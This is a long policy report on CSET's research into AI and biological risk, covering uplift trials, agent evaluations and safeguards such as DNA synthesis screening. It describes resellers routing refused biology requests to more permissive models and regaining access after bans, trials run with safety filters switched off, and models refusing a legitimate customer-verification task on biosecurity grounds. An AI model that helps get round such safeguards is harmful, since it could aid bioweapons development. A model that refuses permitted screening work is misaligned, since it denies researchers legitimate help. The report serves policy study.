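# CSET's Research on AI, Biotechnology and Biosecurity Policy

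## What CSET is and how it studies biotechnology

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation within Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, in Washington. Its researchers study how new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence, affect national and international security. A small group works on biotechnology. It studies how AI changes the chance that pathogens or toxins cause harm, which safeguards governments could adopt, and how the United States and China compete in the life sciences. Officials often decide on these matters with little evidence, and CSET briefs some of them, so it matters who writes and funds its studies and what kind of evidence each one contains.

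### Origins, money and audience

Jason Matheny, a former director of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, assembled CSET's founding team and led the centre when it opened in January 2019. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with programmes on risks from advanced AI and on biosecurity, funded the opening with a recommended grant of $55 million over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* shows that this was an AI grant, with a plan to start with AI and security and perhaps take up other technologies later. Two more grants, of $8 million and $38.92 million, followed in 2021. The three total just under $102 million, which fits CSET's announcement that its funding for 2019 to 2025 had passed $100 million.

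Open Philanthropy also published its doubts about the grant. Its staff worried that CSET might prompt premature regulation by drawing attention to AI as a security matter. They also thought the grant's success depended on Matheny, who has since left the post. Dewey Murdick, the founding head of data science, became director. Helen Toner, another founder and a former Open Philanthropy analyst, succeeded him as interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By July 2026, CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

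Other donors have joined since, several of them with a commercial stake in AI. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are among those that gave between $1 million and $10 million, and Microsoft, Scale AI and Nvidia gave less. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows that the largest gifts listed for that year came from Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls. It lists none from Open Philanthropy. CSET's funding could therefore bias its work in two opposite directions, because its founding funder worries about catastrophic risk from AI and its other donors include companies that sell AI. To protect against bias, CSET says, its staff set the research agenda themselves, partly from questions that policymakers send in, and must disclose outside interests.

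CSET also describes itself as nonpartisan and says that it does not advocate for policies, though its authors may assess which actions would promote security. In practice, assessment and advocacy are hard to separate. Its reports regularly include recommendations to the US government. In April 2025, Vikram Venkatram, one of the biotechnology researchers, and his colleague Jack Corrigan published an opinion article that most readers would call advocacy. "Trump Should Not Abandon March-In Rights" is about the government's power to reclaim patents on inventions that taxpayers funded.

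CSET's audience is mainly policymakers in Washington. Its *2023 Annual Report* lists more than 300 briefings and eight testimonies that year, from a full-time staff of 63 (Toner has since spoken of a team of about 50). In 2025 the biotechnology researchers briefed congressional staff, national security agencies and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to advise it. They also advised officials from Singapore, Sweden, South Korea and Japan on risky biological research. CSET says these briefings directly informed executive branch policy and the commission's final recommendations, but it doesn't name the policies or recommendations, so an outsider cannot easily check the claim.

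### The biotechnology researchers and their output

Caroline Schuerger, then a research fellow, gave an early account of the group's aims in *Caroline Schuerger’s Testimony Before the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense*. She said that CSET was building tools to show how much potentially risky research goes on around the world, to assess the technologies behind it, including AI, and to help design better policy. CSET's *Biotech* page named only three people in October 2026, which is very few for such a wide brief.

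Steph Batalis, a research fellow and biochemist, wrote or co-wrote most of CSET's recent biotechnology work. According to her CSET profile, she has a doctorate in biochemistry and molecular biology from Wake Forest University, with a focus on structural and computational biophysics, and previously worked at the North Carolina Biotechnology Center. Vikram Venkatram, a research analyst, has a policy background. His CSET profile lists a master's degree in security studies and an undergraduate degree in science, technology and international affairs, with a minor in biology. Katherine Quinn, a senior data scientist, has a doctorate in physics from Cornell. According to her CSET profile, she did postdoctoral research on models in biophysics and machine learning, then worked in Congress as a science fellow.

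Two former staff members, Anna Puglisi and Caroline Schuerger, shaped the earlier work. Puglisi, who directed the biotechnology programme, had been the US government's National Counterintelligence Officer for East Asia. Her CSET profile also mentions a biology degree, a period as a visiting scholar at Nankai University in China, and a 2013 book she co-wrote on Chinese industrial espionage. Schuerger holds a doctorate in molecular medicine, according to her CSET profile. These backgrounds partly explain the choice of subjects. A counterintelligence officer is likely to look at Chinese companies as possible arms of the state, and a physicist who builds data tools is likely to do quantitative research.

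The group's early work covered laboratories and preparedness. In August 2022 Schuerger, Sara Abdulla and Puglisi mapped the institutions that host biosafety level 3 laboratories, which work on dangerous microbes under high containment. In the first half of 2023 CSET published a report on readiness for families of viruses that could cause a pandemic, and another that found the US relied too much on foreign vaccine makers and had too little backup manufacturing capacity. A study of gain-of-function research followed in August 2023. The group then turned to AI. Batalis wrote an opinion article on chatbots and bioweapons for *Foreign Policy* in November, which CSET lists beside a brief on antimicrobial resistance, and CSET published an explainer on AI and biological risk the same year. Its 2024 publications included a paper on AI and the DNA synthesis trade, a toolkit of policies against biological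 harm, a report on medical AI in China and Puglisi's study of the Chinese genomics company BGI. In 2025 the group focused more on how science is done and funded. CSET published a blog post in April on how biologists use AI in their published research, followed in August by an analysis of patents from work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a report on apprenticeships in drug manufacturing. On 18 February 2026 Batalis and Ali Crawford wrote about prize competitions as a tool for the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

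That post was still the newest research item on CSET's biotechnology page in October 2026. The September reports listed first under CSET's *Reports* covered AI chips, scientific talent, military coalitions and the semiconductor workforce. One of them, on new ways to link publications with patents, has some bearing on the biotechnology work. Recent posts on CSET's *Blog* covered chips, AI standards and the Chinese military. The biotechnology researchers continued to write for and speak to the press. Batalis, Quinn and Rebecca Gelles argued in *Barron's* in spring 2026 that NIH funding underpins American medical innovation. Venkatram spoke to Bloomberg in April about Chinese biobanks, and Batalis spoke to *The Washington Post* in August about viruses that scientists had generated with AI.

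CSET's long studies of AI and biological risk date from 2023 and 2024. AI has changed a great deal since then, which affects how much weight the studies deserve. CSET's authors have commented on newer systems, but mostly briefly, in other people's articles.

### The terms of the debate

Biological risk, or biorisk, is the chance of harm from pathogens or toxins, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Biosafety measures, such as protective suits, prevent accidental exposure or release. Biosecurity measures, such as background checks on staff, prevent theft, misuse and deliberate release. A careful, well-meaning scientist can pass every background check and still have an accident. Accidental releases tend to get less attention than malicious use in discussions of AI, but the Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) argues that they are already a serious vulnerability and that AI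 is expanding what biological researchers can do.

Knowledge, tools and materials are "dual use" when they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, as much of modern biology does. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says that AI tools that speed up drug discovery and the design of messenger RNA can also reduce the expertise, time and money needed to make a biological weapon. Few people in the field propose banning a tool outright, because a ban would sacrifice some medical benefits. They usually argue instead about who should have access and who should oversee use.

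This literature covers two kinds of AI that headlines often conflate. A chatbot is a language model trained on text that answers in text. People with no scientific training can use one to get information or advice. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and produces predictions, simulations or designs for molecules or living systems. Semafor's *Scientists unveil new AI-made viruses* (2026) compares a model trained on DNA to ChatGPT, which was trained on words. Researchers used the DNA model to generate entire genomes for viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to humans. People mainly fear that chatbots could enable more people to attempt harm, and that design tools could enable people who are already skilled to attempt something worse.

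The boundary has become less clear. The Congressional Research Service's brief *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* discusses science-focused chatbots, which some researchers call "AI scientists," that could propose new ideas and experiments. The brief also states, as CSET's work does repeatedly, that an AI-generated design is a theoretical prediction until somebody physically makes and tests it.

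Synthesis screening applies at that step. Many laboratories order custom DNA and RNA from commercial suppliers. Screening means that the supplier checks both the order and the customer. In customer screening, the supplier checks whether the buyer is qualified and has a legitimate purpose. Screening appeals to policymakers because a check on a physical order works regardless of which AI model, if any, produced the design. However, it works only where sellers carry it out, and the Belfer Center notes that not all of the private market in the United States is required to screen.

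"Gain-of-function research" has caused more political trouble than any other term here. It refers to experiments that increase a pathogen's ability to cause disease, while loss-of-function research decreases it. Both have contributed to vaccines, genetics and gene therapy. The dispute is over a subset of studies on highly virulent pathogens that could spread widely among people if released accidentally or deliberately. In a September 2023 opinion article, "Gain-of-Function Risk Is Not One-Size-Fits-All", Batalis and Schuerger argued against treating the whole field alike. Any rule about such research, and any attempt to count it, depends heavily on how one defines the disputed subset.

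### Four methods, and several kinds of publication

CSET's biotechnology authors have used four methods, which answer different questions.

Scenario analysis involves breaking a possible harm into the steps that would lead to it and examining what AI changes at each step. Batalis used it in the 2023 explainer. It is useful for finding where AI could matter and where a safeguard might prevent the harm, but it doesn't estimate how likely anyone is to follow those steps.

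A policy review compares existing rules to identify who must follow them, what they cover and what gaps they leave. The 2024 toolkit is the main example. Reading a rule closely can reveal a gap, but finding out whether the rule works in practice requires inspections, incident records or experiments.

Counting papers and patents shows who does what kind of research, where, and whether the amount is growing. For the gain-of-function study, the researchers combined machine learning, which can sort far more papers than people can read, with review by subject experts. For the 2022 laboratory map, no comprehensive list of biosafety level 3 laboratories existed, so the researchers inferred their locations from English-language articles published between 2006 and 2021 and indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A laboratory that published nothing in English in those years would not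 appear on the map. Quinn's patent work extends the approach by grouping patents that cite one another or use similar wording, which lets the researchers trace public money into inventions.

Finally, CSET uses company records to study ownership, subsidies and ties to a government. Puglisi used this approach on BGI to ask how market economies should deal with a Chinese "national champion", a firm that the state favours and supports. These records can show that a government has money or influence in a company, but it is much harder to tell from them what the government does with that influence.

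A publication's form matters as well as its method. Reports and data briefs are reviewed and have room to set out sources and procedure, though CSET runs the review itself rather than a scientific journal. Data snapshots are quick looks at one of CSET's datasets. Blog posts are shorter and often respond to events, as when CSET researchers went through the biotechnology provisions of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In 2023 CSET published roughly as many blog posts and commentaries as reports, more than 50 of each, so a citation to "CSET research" could mean either.

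CSET's authors also respond to government requests for comment. An agency sets the questions, and they answer with recommendations, usually based on work they have already done. In December 2024, Batalis and Venkatram wrote one such response for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, on safety considerations for chemical and biological AI models. In opinion articles, authors argue a case to general readers under their own names. *Use all the tools of the trade* (2025), for example, is CSET's announcement of one in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These articles show fairly well what Batalis and Venkatram now think, but they are weaker evidence than the reports that those views are right.

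## Scenario analysis: what AI adds to biological risk

In *AI and Biorisk* (2023), Batalis first asked what biological harm people could already do without AI, and then what chatbots and biological design tools would change. CSET calls risk that exists without AI "AI-agnostic" and the part that AI increases "AI-enhanced". Separating the two keeps analysts from blaming AI for dangers that already existed.

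### The 2023 argument

Batalis divided people into scientific novices and trained scientists. She found many places where a novice could learn the basics. American high-school students learn the principles of genetic engineering and try some of it in class; 237,338 of them took the Advanced Placement Biology exam in 2022. More than 75,000 people have competed in iGEM, a synthetic biology contest for student teams. Certificate courses train workers for drug factories, and universities and equipment makers post instructional videos online. She concluded that information is not a high barrier, even for beginners. Practical success is harder, and lack of laboratory experience could stop a malicious beginner. One who tried anyway would more likely aim for a known pathogen or toxin than a new one. Trained scientists can already recreate or modify known pathogens, using published papers and their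 own experience.

A chatbot can give a novice a plain-language explanation, which saves them from finding sources, choosing between them and learning their vocabulary. It may save an expert time on literature searches or calculations, but in Batalis's view it does not fundamentally change what the expert can do. Design tools matter mainly to experts. In 2023 a user needed biology and programming skills to choose a tool, set it up and judge its predictions, and then needed a laboratory to make and test the result. For someone with those skills and a laboratory, a tool could reduce laboratory work by narrowing a long list of candidates. Batalis expected the greatest effect on risk where experts used the tools to design new or modified threats.

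She also considered unintended harm. A chatbot might leave out a safety precaution or invent a procedure, and a design tool's prediction might have the opposite effect from the one its user wanted.

Batalis drew three conclusions. First, biological harm is already possible without AI, even for non-experts, so governments need safeguards at several points in the process. Second, risk varies so much between actors and tools that each policy should target a defined scenario. For example, conditions on federal research grants will not affect a lone attacker without a grant. Third, the existing rules on risky research need clearer definitions, because they already cover the step of turning a digital design into a physical pathogen. Her analysis considered only the tools available in autumn 2023.

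The argument depends mainly on the claim that harm is possible without AI, and the evidence for that claim is weaker than it looks. A school syllabus shows that the pieces of knowledge are easy to find, but not that a beginner could put them together and make them work. If information is easy to find, a chatbot that only informs adds little, but one that coaches someone through failed experiments or operates design tools for a beginner could add more. Batalis called chatbots that operate such tools "interpreters" and judged them not yet mature enough to fully enable a beginner. She also pointed out that the mere belief that chatbots make weapons easier to develop could matter if it attracts people who had assumed such weapons were out of reach, an effect that tests of skill would not detect.

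### What novices can do with AI

In a 2025 explainer on AI safety evaluations, CSET distinguished between asking "is the model capable?" and asking "is the model useful?" An exam tests capability. An uplift study measures usefulness by comparing people who have access to a model with people who don't. Both measure proxies, since nobody tests a model by carrying out an attack. A model can score highly on an exam about material that anyone could find online. The results of an uplift study depend heavily on who takes part, and in one RAND study of attack planning, participants' expertise mattered more than their access to a chatbot.

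The 2023 picture of AI capability is out of date. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical troubleshooting, even in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such ability. They asked 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments to solve hard problems on a computer. Some had several AI models and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

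*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, gives the rates behind that multiplier as about 5% correct without AI and 17% with it, so the novices still got most answers wrong. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, whereas the novices had ample time. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

The best evidence on practical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest and longest controlled trial of its kind. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stood in for the main stages of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed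 the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The AI group did get further. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a credible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core sequence.

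These results largely support Batalis's view that laboratory skill is important. The internet-only group is a rare test of her claim that novices can cause harm without AI. A few of its members completed the sequence, but a person starting from nothing would find it much harder. The researchers had supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, and about half the participants were studying or had studied a biological science.

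The results surprised specialists. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction). According to Hong and colleagues, respondents expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish.

Lack of skill may not have been the only obstacle, though. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), working with colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND, compared participants' AI conversations with their laboratory notebooks. They focused on a planning decision that required no manual skill. The original analysis implied that 56 people in the AI group had made the right decision, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan. Of those 29,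 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, but 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes.

The 41% is an upper estimate, because people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Evidence that a newer model gives better advice is also weaker than a new trial with beginners would be. Still, the finding weakens one reason for reassurance from 2023, when Batalis noted that nobody checks chatbot answers for accuracy, so it was unclear whether they were good enough to create a real risk. If bad advice was a large part of the barrier, it becomes less of an obstacle as models improve.

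AI developers have run their own trials, mostly of planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Amazon researchers and outside specialists. They recruited people with some college science but no degree in the subject to write attack plans, which experts graded without knowing who had used AI. Some of the AI-assisted plans earned expert-level ratings for their instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material gain only for radiological weapons, not for biological ones.

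Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a smaller trial that compared novices using Beam, the company's model, with novices using Kimi K3, a rival model. The trial covered a single pathogen and was too small to produce statistically significant results. Reflection says it is at an early stage of running laboratory trials for more capable models. Batalis asked what AI adds to the internet, whereas Reflection's trial examined what one more model adds when Kimi K3 is already available. That comparison makes sense for deciding whether to release a product, but a long series of small additions could add up to a large one without any single comparison revealing it.

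### Where "interpreters" stand in 2026

According to Batalis, an interpreter would have to understand a request in plain language, choose and program a suitable design tool, explain the results, and then either write a laboratory procedure or control the equipment itself. Researchers have since tested several of these abilities separately.

Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND tested seven AI agents (language models that can browse the web, run software and carry out multi-step tasks) in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026). Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse at choosing a tool for a realistic research problem. The agents could operate two design tools on simple exercises, but most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data. Models that companies keep on their own servers also frequently refused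 the riskier requests. Giving an agent more biological detail did not reliably help, so even a trained biologist might not know how to get good results from one.

Agents have made more progress with equipment. Every agent that Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested in *ABC-Bench* beat the median expert on three computer-based tasks, one of which was writing code for laboratory robots. A beginner would still need access to a robot to run the code. The agents did best where they could draw on published knowledge and less well on a task that needed new reasoning.

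Choosing the next experiment is harder for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 real decisions from the records of drug discovery and genomics laboratories and asked agents to choose the next experiment. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely picked the right next one. Their responses to one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Unlike an experienced scientist, a novice usually can't supply such a hint, so expertise still matters even when the model has more knowledge than its user.

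Batalis's judgement that interpreters are immature probably still holds for the job as a whole, though no longer for each part of it. None of these researchers gave a beginner the complete chain and measured how far that person got. Until somebody does, the safest description is that agents can do much of what she listed, but not reliably.

### Experts and the Anthropic cases

There is much less evidence about experts. An organiser of the 2025 laboratory trial, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), explained that this is because expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, and success in original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

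Batalis gave a biological reason to doubt that design tools would make experts much more dangerous. Living systems behave differently from the data the tools learn from. In an earlier study, she and her CSET colleagues found a mutation that strengthened a virus in cell culture but weakened it in living organisms. Over 90% of new drugs fail in clinical trials, even after promising laboratory and animal results. This evidence is a good reason not to treat a design as a weapon, but a well-equipped laboratory can test many designs and discard the failures. Some designs do work, including the AI-generated viruses that infect bacteria.

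Batalis's two categories, novices and experts, also leave out people in between. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that experts in neighbouring disciplines may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A chemist or programmer moving into biology fits neither category, and may gain more from AI than a novice or an expert would.

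Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the most direct look at how experts use AI. It describes five cases in which people used the company's Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm.

In one case, Anthropic's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a virus. The request came through a reseller platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and the platform's developers had built a way to send refused requests to a competitor's model. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning bird flu experiments with Claude. The filter limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged that they had provided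 mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

A customer of a different reseller used the much stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application on another family of viruses in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. The last two cases involved state-supported research on venoms and toxins, with largely therapeutic aims. One of these researchers told Claude to keep the identities of certain molecules vague in progress reports. Anthropic's filter let through most of the work in these three cases because the company had designed it to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons.

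Much of this fits Batalis's account of experts who use chatbots to save time, but writing a hypothesis and designing the experiments to test it go beyond the routine tasks she had in mind. The toxin work also makes her distinction between chatbots and design tools less clear, since one researcher used Claude to help develop a design system. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models.

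The cases have limits as evidence. Anthropic selected them from its own records and withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. It could see conversations but little of what happened in the laboratories. Some of the users' secrecy is ordinary, because anyone in an unsupported country has to hide their location to use Claude. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic presents the cases as evidence of dual-use research linked to states, not of an imminent threat that Claude has made worse.

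### The case for urgent measures on AI

Timing is a strong argument for governments and companies to act on AI now. The organiser writing for METR notes that companies released four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running. By the time a careful study appears, newer models have replaced the ones it tested. Companies used to be able to rule out danger by showing that a model did worse than experts on biology tests, but they can no longer do this with most of those tests. Safety filters take months to build and would come too late if companies waited for a trial to prove the need, so companies should develop them beforehand. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

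Others doubt that inexperience will hold people back for long. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) and their colleagues at SecureBio draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* to warn biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience as a barrier. Current safeguards also leave gaps. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' protections. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that researchers from several universities have complained that developers often release biological models without basic safety assessments.

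Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or will within two to three years. The survey shows how widespread the worry is, but it is weak evidence of the size of the risk, because the specialists who tried to predict the results of the 2025 trial overestimated how much AI would help.

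The likely reply from CSET's researchers can only be inferred from their texts. They probably would not reject AI-specific measures outright, since Batalis and Venkatram have advised the US standards agency on safety for chemical and biological models. They would probably ask which user and which scenario a measure targets. They would add that a chatbot filter, unlike a check on physical orders, does nothing about someone who never uses a chatbot. Batalis also warned against overbearing rules that hinder beneficial research. They would have to concede some ground on testing, because CSET acknowledged after a December 2024 workshop that evaluation methods had not kept pace with AI. That makes it harder to insist on strong evidence before acting.

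Anthropic's experience supports both sides. After the company banned the reseller platform's accounts, the operator regained access within days and began routing biology questions to more permissive models. Yet the researcher planning bird flu experiments could use only Anthropic's weakest models for weeks, and the company estimates that they gave far less help than its stronger models would have.

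## Policy reviews: which safeguards CSET recommends

Batalis ended her 2023 explainer by advising governments to place safeguards at several steps on the way to harm. Her 2024 report, *Anticipating Biological Risk*, lists possible safeguards, most of which other experts had already suggested, and matches each to the step it would affect.

### Two pathways to harm

Batalis follows two people, one who wants to cause harm with a pathogen or toxin and a scientist whose legitimate experiment ends in an accident. Both start with a planning phase, in which they form an idea, gather information and sometimes design a biological change on a computer. The scientist usually has to apply for funding as well. In the physical phase, they obtain materials and work with them. Harm becomes possible once somebody is exposed, and an infection may then spread. Publication is another outcome of the scientist's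 pathway, since findings from responsible work can help somebody else do harm.

The map shows that a rule about AI models can cover only a small part of either pathway, because AI mostly affects planning. It also helps match safeguards to problems. For example, better methods for tracing an outbreak to its source may deter an attacker who fears getting caught, but they won't prevent a lab accident such as a spilled sample.

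Batalis draws four findings from the map. Some safeguards serve both pathways and others only one, so policymakers should first decide which scenario they are addressing. The US government oversees research mainly through its grants, so it has little control over privately funded work and knows little about it. Many departments and agencies share responsibility for biological safety and need to coordinate better. Finally, nobody has clearly defined which biological outcomes count as concerning, which makes it hard for agencies to rank threats or test safeguards. The finding about funding is the best supported, because anyone can check it against the rules.

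She also argues that the United States should adopt "imperfect but feasible safeguards" now, while paying to develop better ones, rather than wait for complete protection. She notes that any list of regulated pathogens leaves out some harmful agents, including future ones. A rule with an imperfect list still reduces risk compared with no rule.

*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls static lists insufficient for a world in which people can easily design new organisms, though it places that ability considerably beyond today's most advanced AI. CSIS and Batalis disagree less than they seem to, because CSIS wants more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Batalis also wants to improve the lists. A bigger worry is that a government with an imperfect rule may lose interest in improving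 it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) gives some grounds for this. The US health department issued voluntary guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and, by the paper's account, began to update it only in 2022.

### Safeguards on AI models

Developers can leave dangerous data out of a model's training. The excluded data might be accounts of past attacks for a chatbot, or the genomes of some pathogens for a biological design tool. Batalis cautions that users of an open model can train it further on the missing data, and that developers have little reason to remove data if the model then performs worse.

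Developers can also test a model before release, for instance by having people try to get past its safeguards. When Batalis wrote in October 2024, no standard guidelines defined which outputs count as a biological risk. She suggested starting from the definitions in research oversight rules and export controls. That December, CSET referred officials to her toolkit in *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models*, its response to the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST.

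Two years later, companies still largely decide for themselves how to test. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has not passed a law giving any agency broad authority over AI. In May 2026, OpenAI published its own framework for assessing biological and other risks. It also offers up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In June, Anthropic proposed that governments require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a public agency.

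Access controls limit who can use a model, through logins, checks on credentials or both. A developer that hosts its own model can also record what people ask and look for unusual patterns. Batalis leaves open which biological tools need such controls. A tool that predicts how easily a pathogen spreads is an obvious candidate. A general tool for generating protein structures is much harder to classify, because it has many ordinary uses but people could also misuse it.

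These controls would burden academic scientists the most. University groups built many of the biological tools and released them openly, as is the norm in their field. Monitoring and some other safeguards work only if the developer keeps control of the model, and these groups often can't afford to host one. Requiring hosting without funding it could push some tools out of use. Poorly funded laboratories would suffer most, since they use the tools to avoid buying expensive equipment and running extra experiments.

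Restricting chatbots is easier to justify than restricting biological design tools, because few users lose much when a chatbot declines to discuss past biological attacks. The ability to predict and change living systems makes a design tool both useful and dangerous, so a developer can't easily remove the danger without losing the benefit.

Some companies have since restricted their strongest models. CSET lists a *TIME* article, with comments from Batalis, about limits on access to OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind and Anthropic's Claude Mythos and who should govern it. Owens (2026) reports in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Anthropic withholds protein design and other biological research capabilities from general users of its most capable model. The company therefore decides who counts as a legitimate scientist, which DNA suppliers have found difficult for years.

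### Screening DNA orders and customers

Six months before the toolkit, CSET published its most definite recommendation on biosecurity in *Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Batalis, Schuerger and colleagues, 2024). Batalis and Schuerger, with Gigi Gronvall and Matthew Walsh of Johns Hopkins University, examined what chatbots and biological design tools mean for companies that sell custom DNA. The four relied on their experience in the field and ran no tests. Their view of what the two kinds of AI add was close to that of the 2023 explainer.

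The paper makes six recommendations to the US government, meant to keep the benefits of AI while reducing the risks. The most urgent is to require, as soon as possible, that suppliers screen orders. The authors expect design tools to make such a rule less effective over time, so they also want the government to start preparing for that now. The argument resembles Batalis's later case for imperfect safeguards, but here she and her co-authors say which safeguard should come soon.

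The toolkit explains why screening is hard to do well. Suppliers compare orders with fairly short lists of sequences from regulated pathogens. Extending the lists is difficult because a sequence's risk depends on how it's used, and scientists don't know what many sequences do. AI could help. IARPA, the intelligence research agency, ran a programme, Fun GCAT, to develop software that predicts from a sequence whether it could be harmful. Someone would still have to decide how harmful a sequence must look, and how sure the software must be, before a supplier delays an order.

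Customer screening takes time because a supplier must confirm who customers are and judge their credentials and purpose. There are many research institutions, scientists change jobs, and suppliers are often unfamiliar with new companies and small foreign universities. Batalis warns that judgements of legitimacy can therefore be unfair as well as slow. She reports a proposal for a central service that would verify customers for all suppliers, which would save them work and could reveal worrying patterns across several suppliers.

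*Safeguarding Mail-Order DNA Synthesis in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* also discusses how AI could strengthen screening, and there is now some evidence that it can. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the profiles of 41 researchers, each with a simulated order for a sensitive sequence. The models checked details such as the researcher's employer, email address and earlier work. The best model flagged problems correctly 90.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% for two human experts. Screening a customer cost $1.18 with the model's help, including the time of a person who made the final decision, and $14.04 when people worked without AI.

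Cost matters because it discourages suppliers from checking customers at all. The test was small, though, and both experts were co-authors, one of whom builds screening software for a living. The profiles described real scientists, so the results don't show how well either method would detect a customer who lies. The researchers also left out several models, including GPT-5, that often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Batalis had warned of a similar problem, that restrictions on chatbots could make them less useful for biosafety research.

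Batalis would also consider customer screening for other products and services, including some equipment and "cloud laboratories", which run experiments for remote clients. In 2024 no rule required cloud laboratories to meet biosecurity standards, although many leading companies had adopted their own. She suggests that a person approve each requested experiment and that the laboratory keep records. She leaves open which services are risky enough to justify the expense.

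### Support for laboratories and public health

Many of the remaining safeguards would be worth having even if AI did not exist. According to Batalis, the biosafety officers who help keep research institutions' laboratory work safe often lack resources and keep acquiring new duties. She suggests paying for more officers, training them consistently and setting up networks for institutions to share good practice. She also wants systems that let staff report accidents and near-accidents without blame, and more research into why containment fails. For example, a study of how containment equipment ages could show when laboratories need to replace it.

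*A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, supports her decision to treat accidents as a separate pathway. GovAI argues that if AI leads more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, accidents may also increase, particularly among hobbyists and new laboratories without biosafety staff. This is a reasonable inference from the amount of activity, but the effect has not yet been measured.

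Batalis recommends better disease surveillance, both to deter attackers and to detect outbreaks early. The responsible US agencies work separately and need to share data. They also need tests that can detect pathogens nobody was looking for. She also recommends funding drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests that work against many diseases or that scientists can adapt quickly. These measures help whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate. AI may also help, for instance by detecting early signs of an outbreak, a subject Batalis has since commented on for Axios.

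### Two laboratories under the 2024 rules

A hypothetical example shows how much US oversight of research depended on who paid for it. Suppose two laboratories were developing a vaccine in 2024. Both changed the same gene in the same pathogen, which was on the government's list of select agents, and both bought custom DNA. One had a federal grant, and the other belonged to a company with no federal money. Batalis's review of the US rules implies that they would have applied to the two laboratories as follows.

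| Rule or guidance in 2024 | What it asked for | Laboratory with a federal grant | Private laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Guidelines | A biosafety committee reviews the risks and sets containment before work starts | Bound | Not bound |
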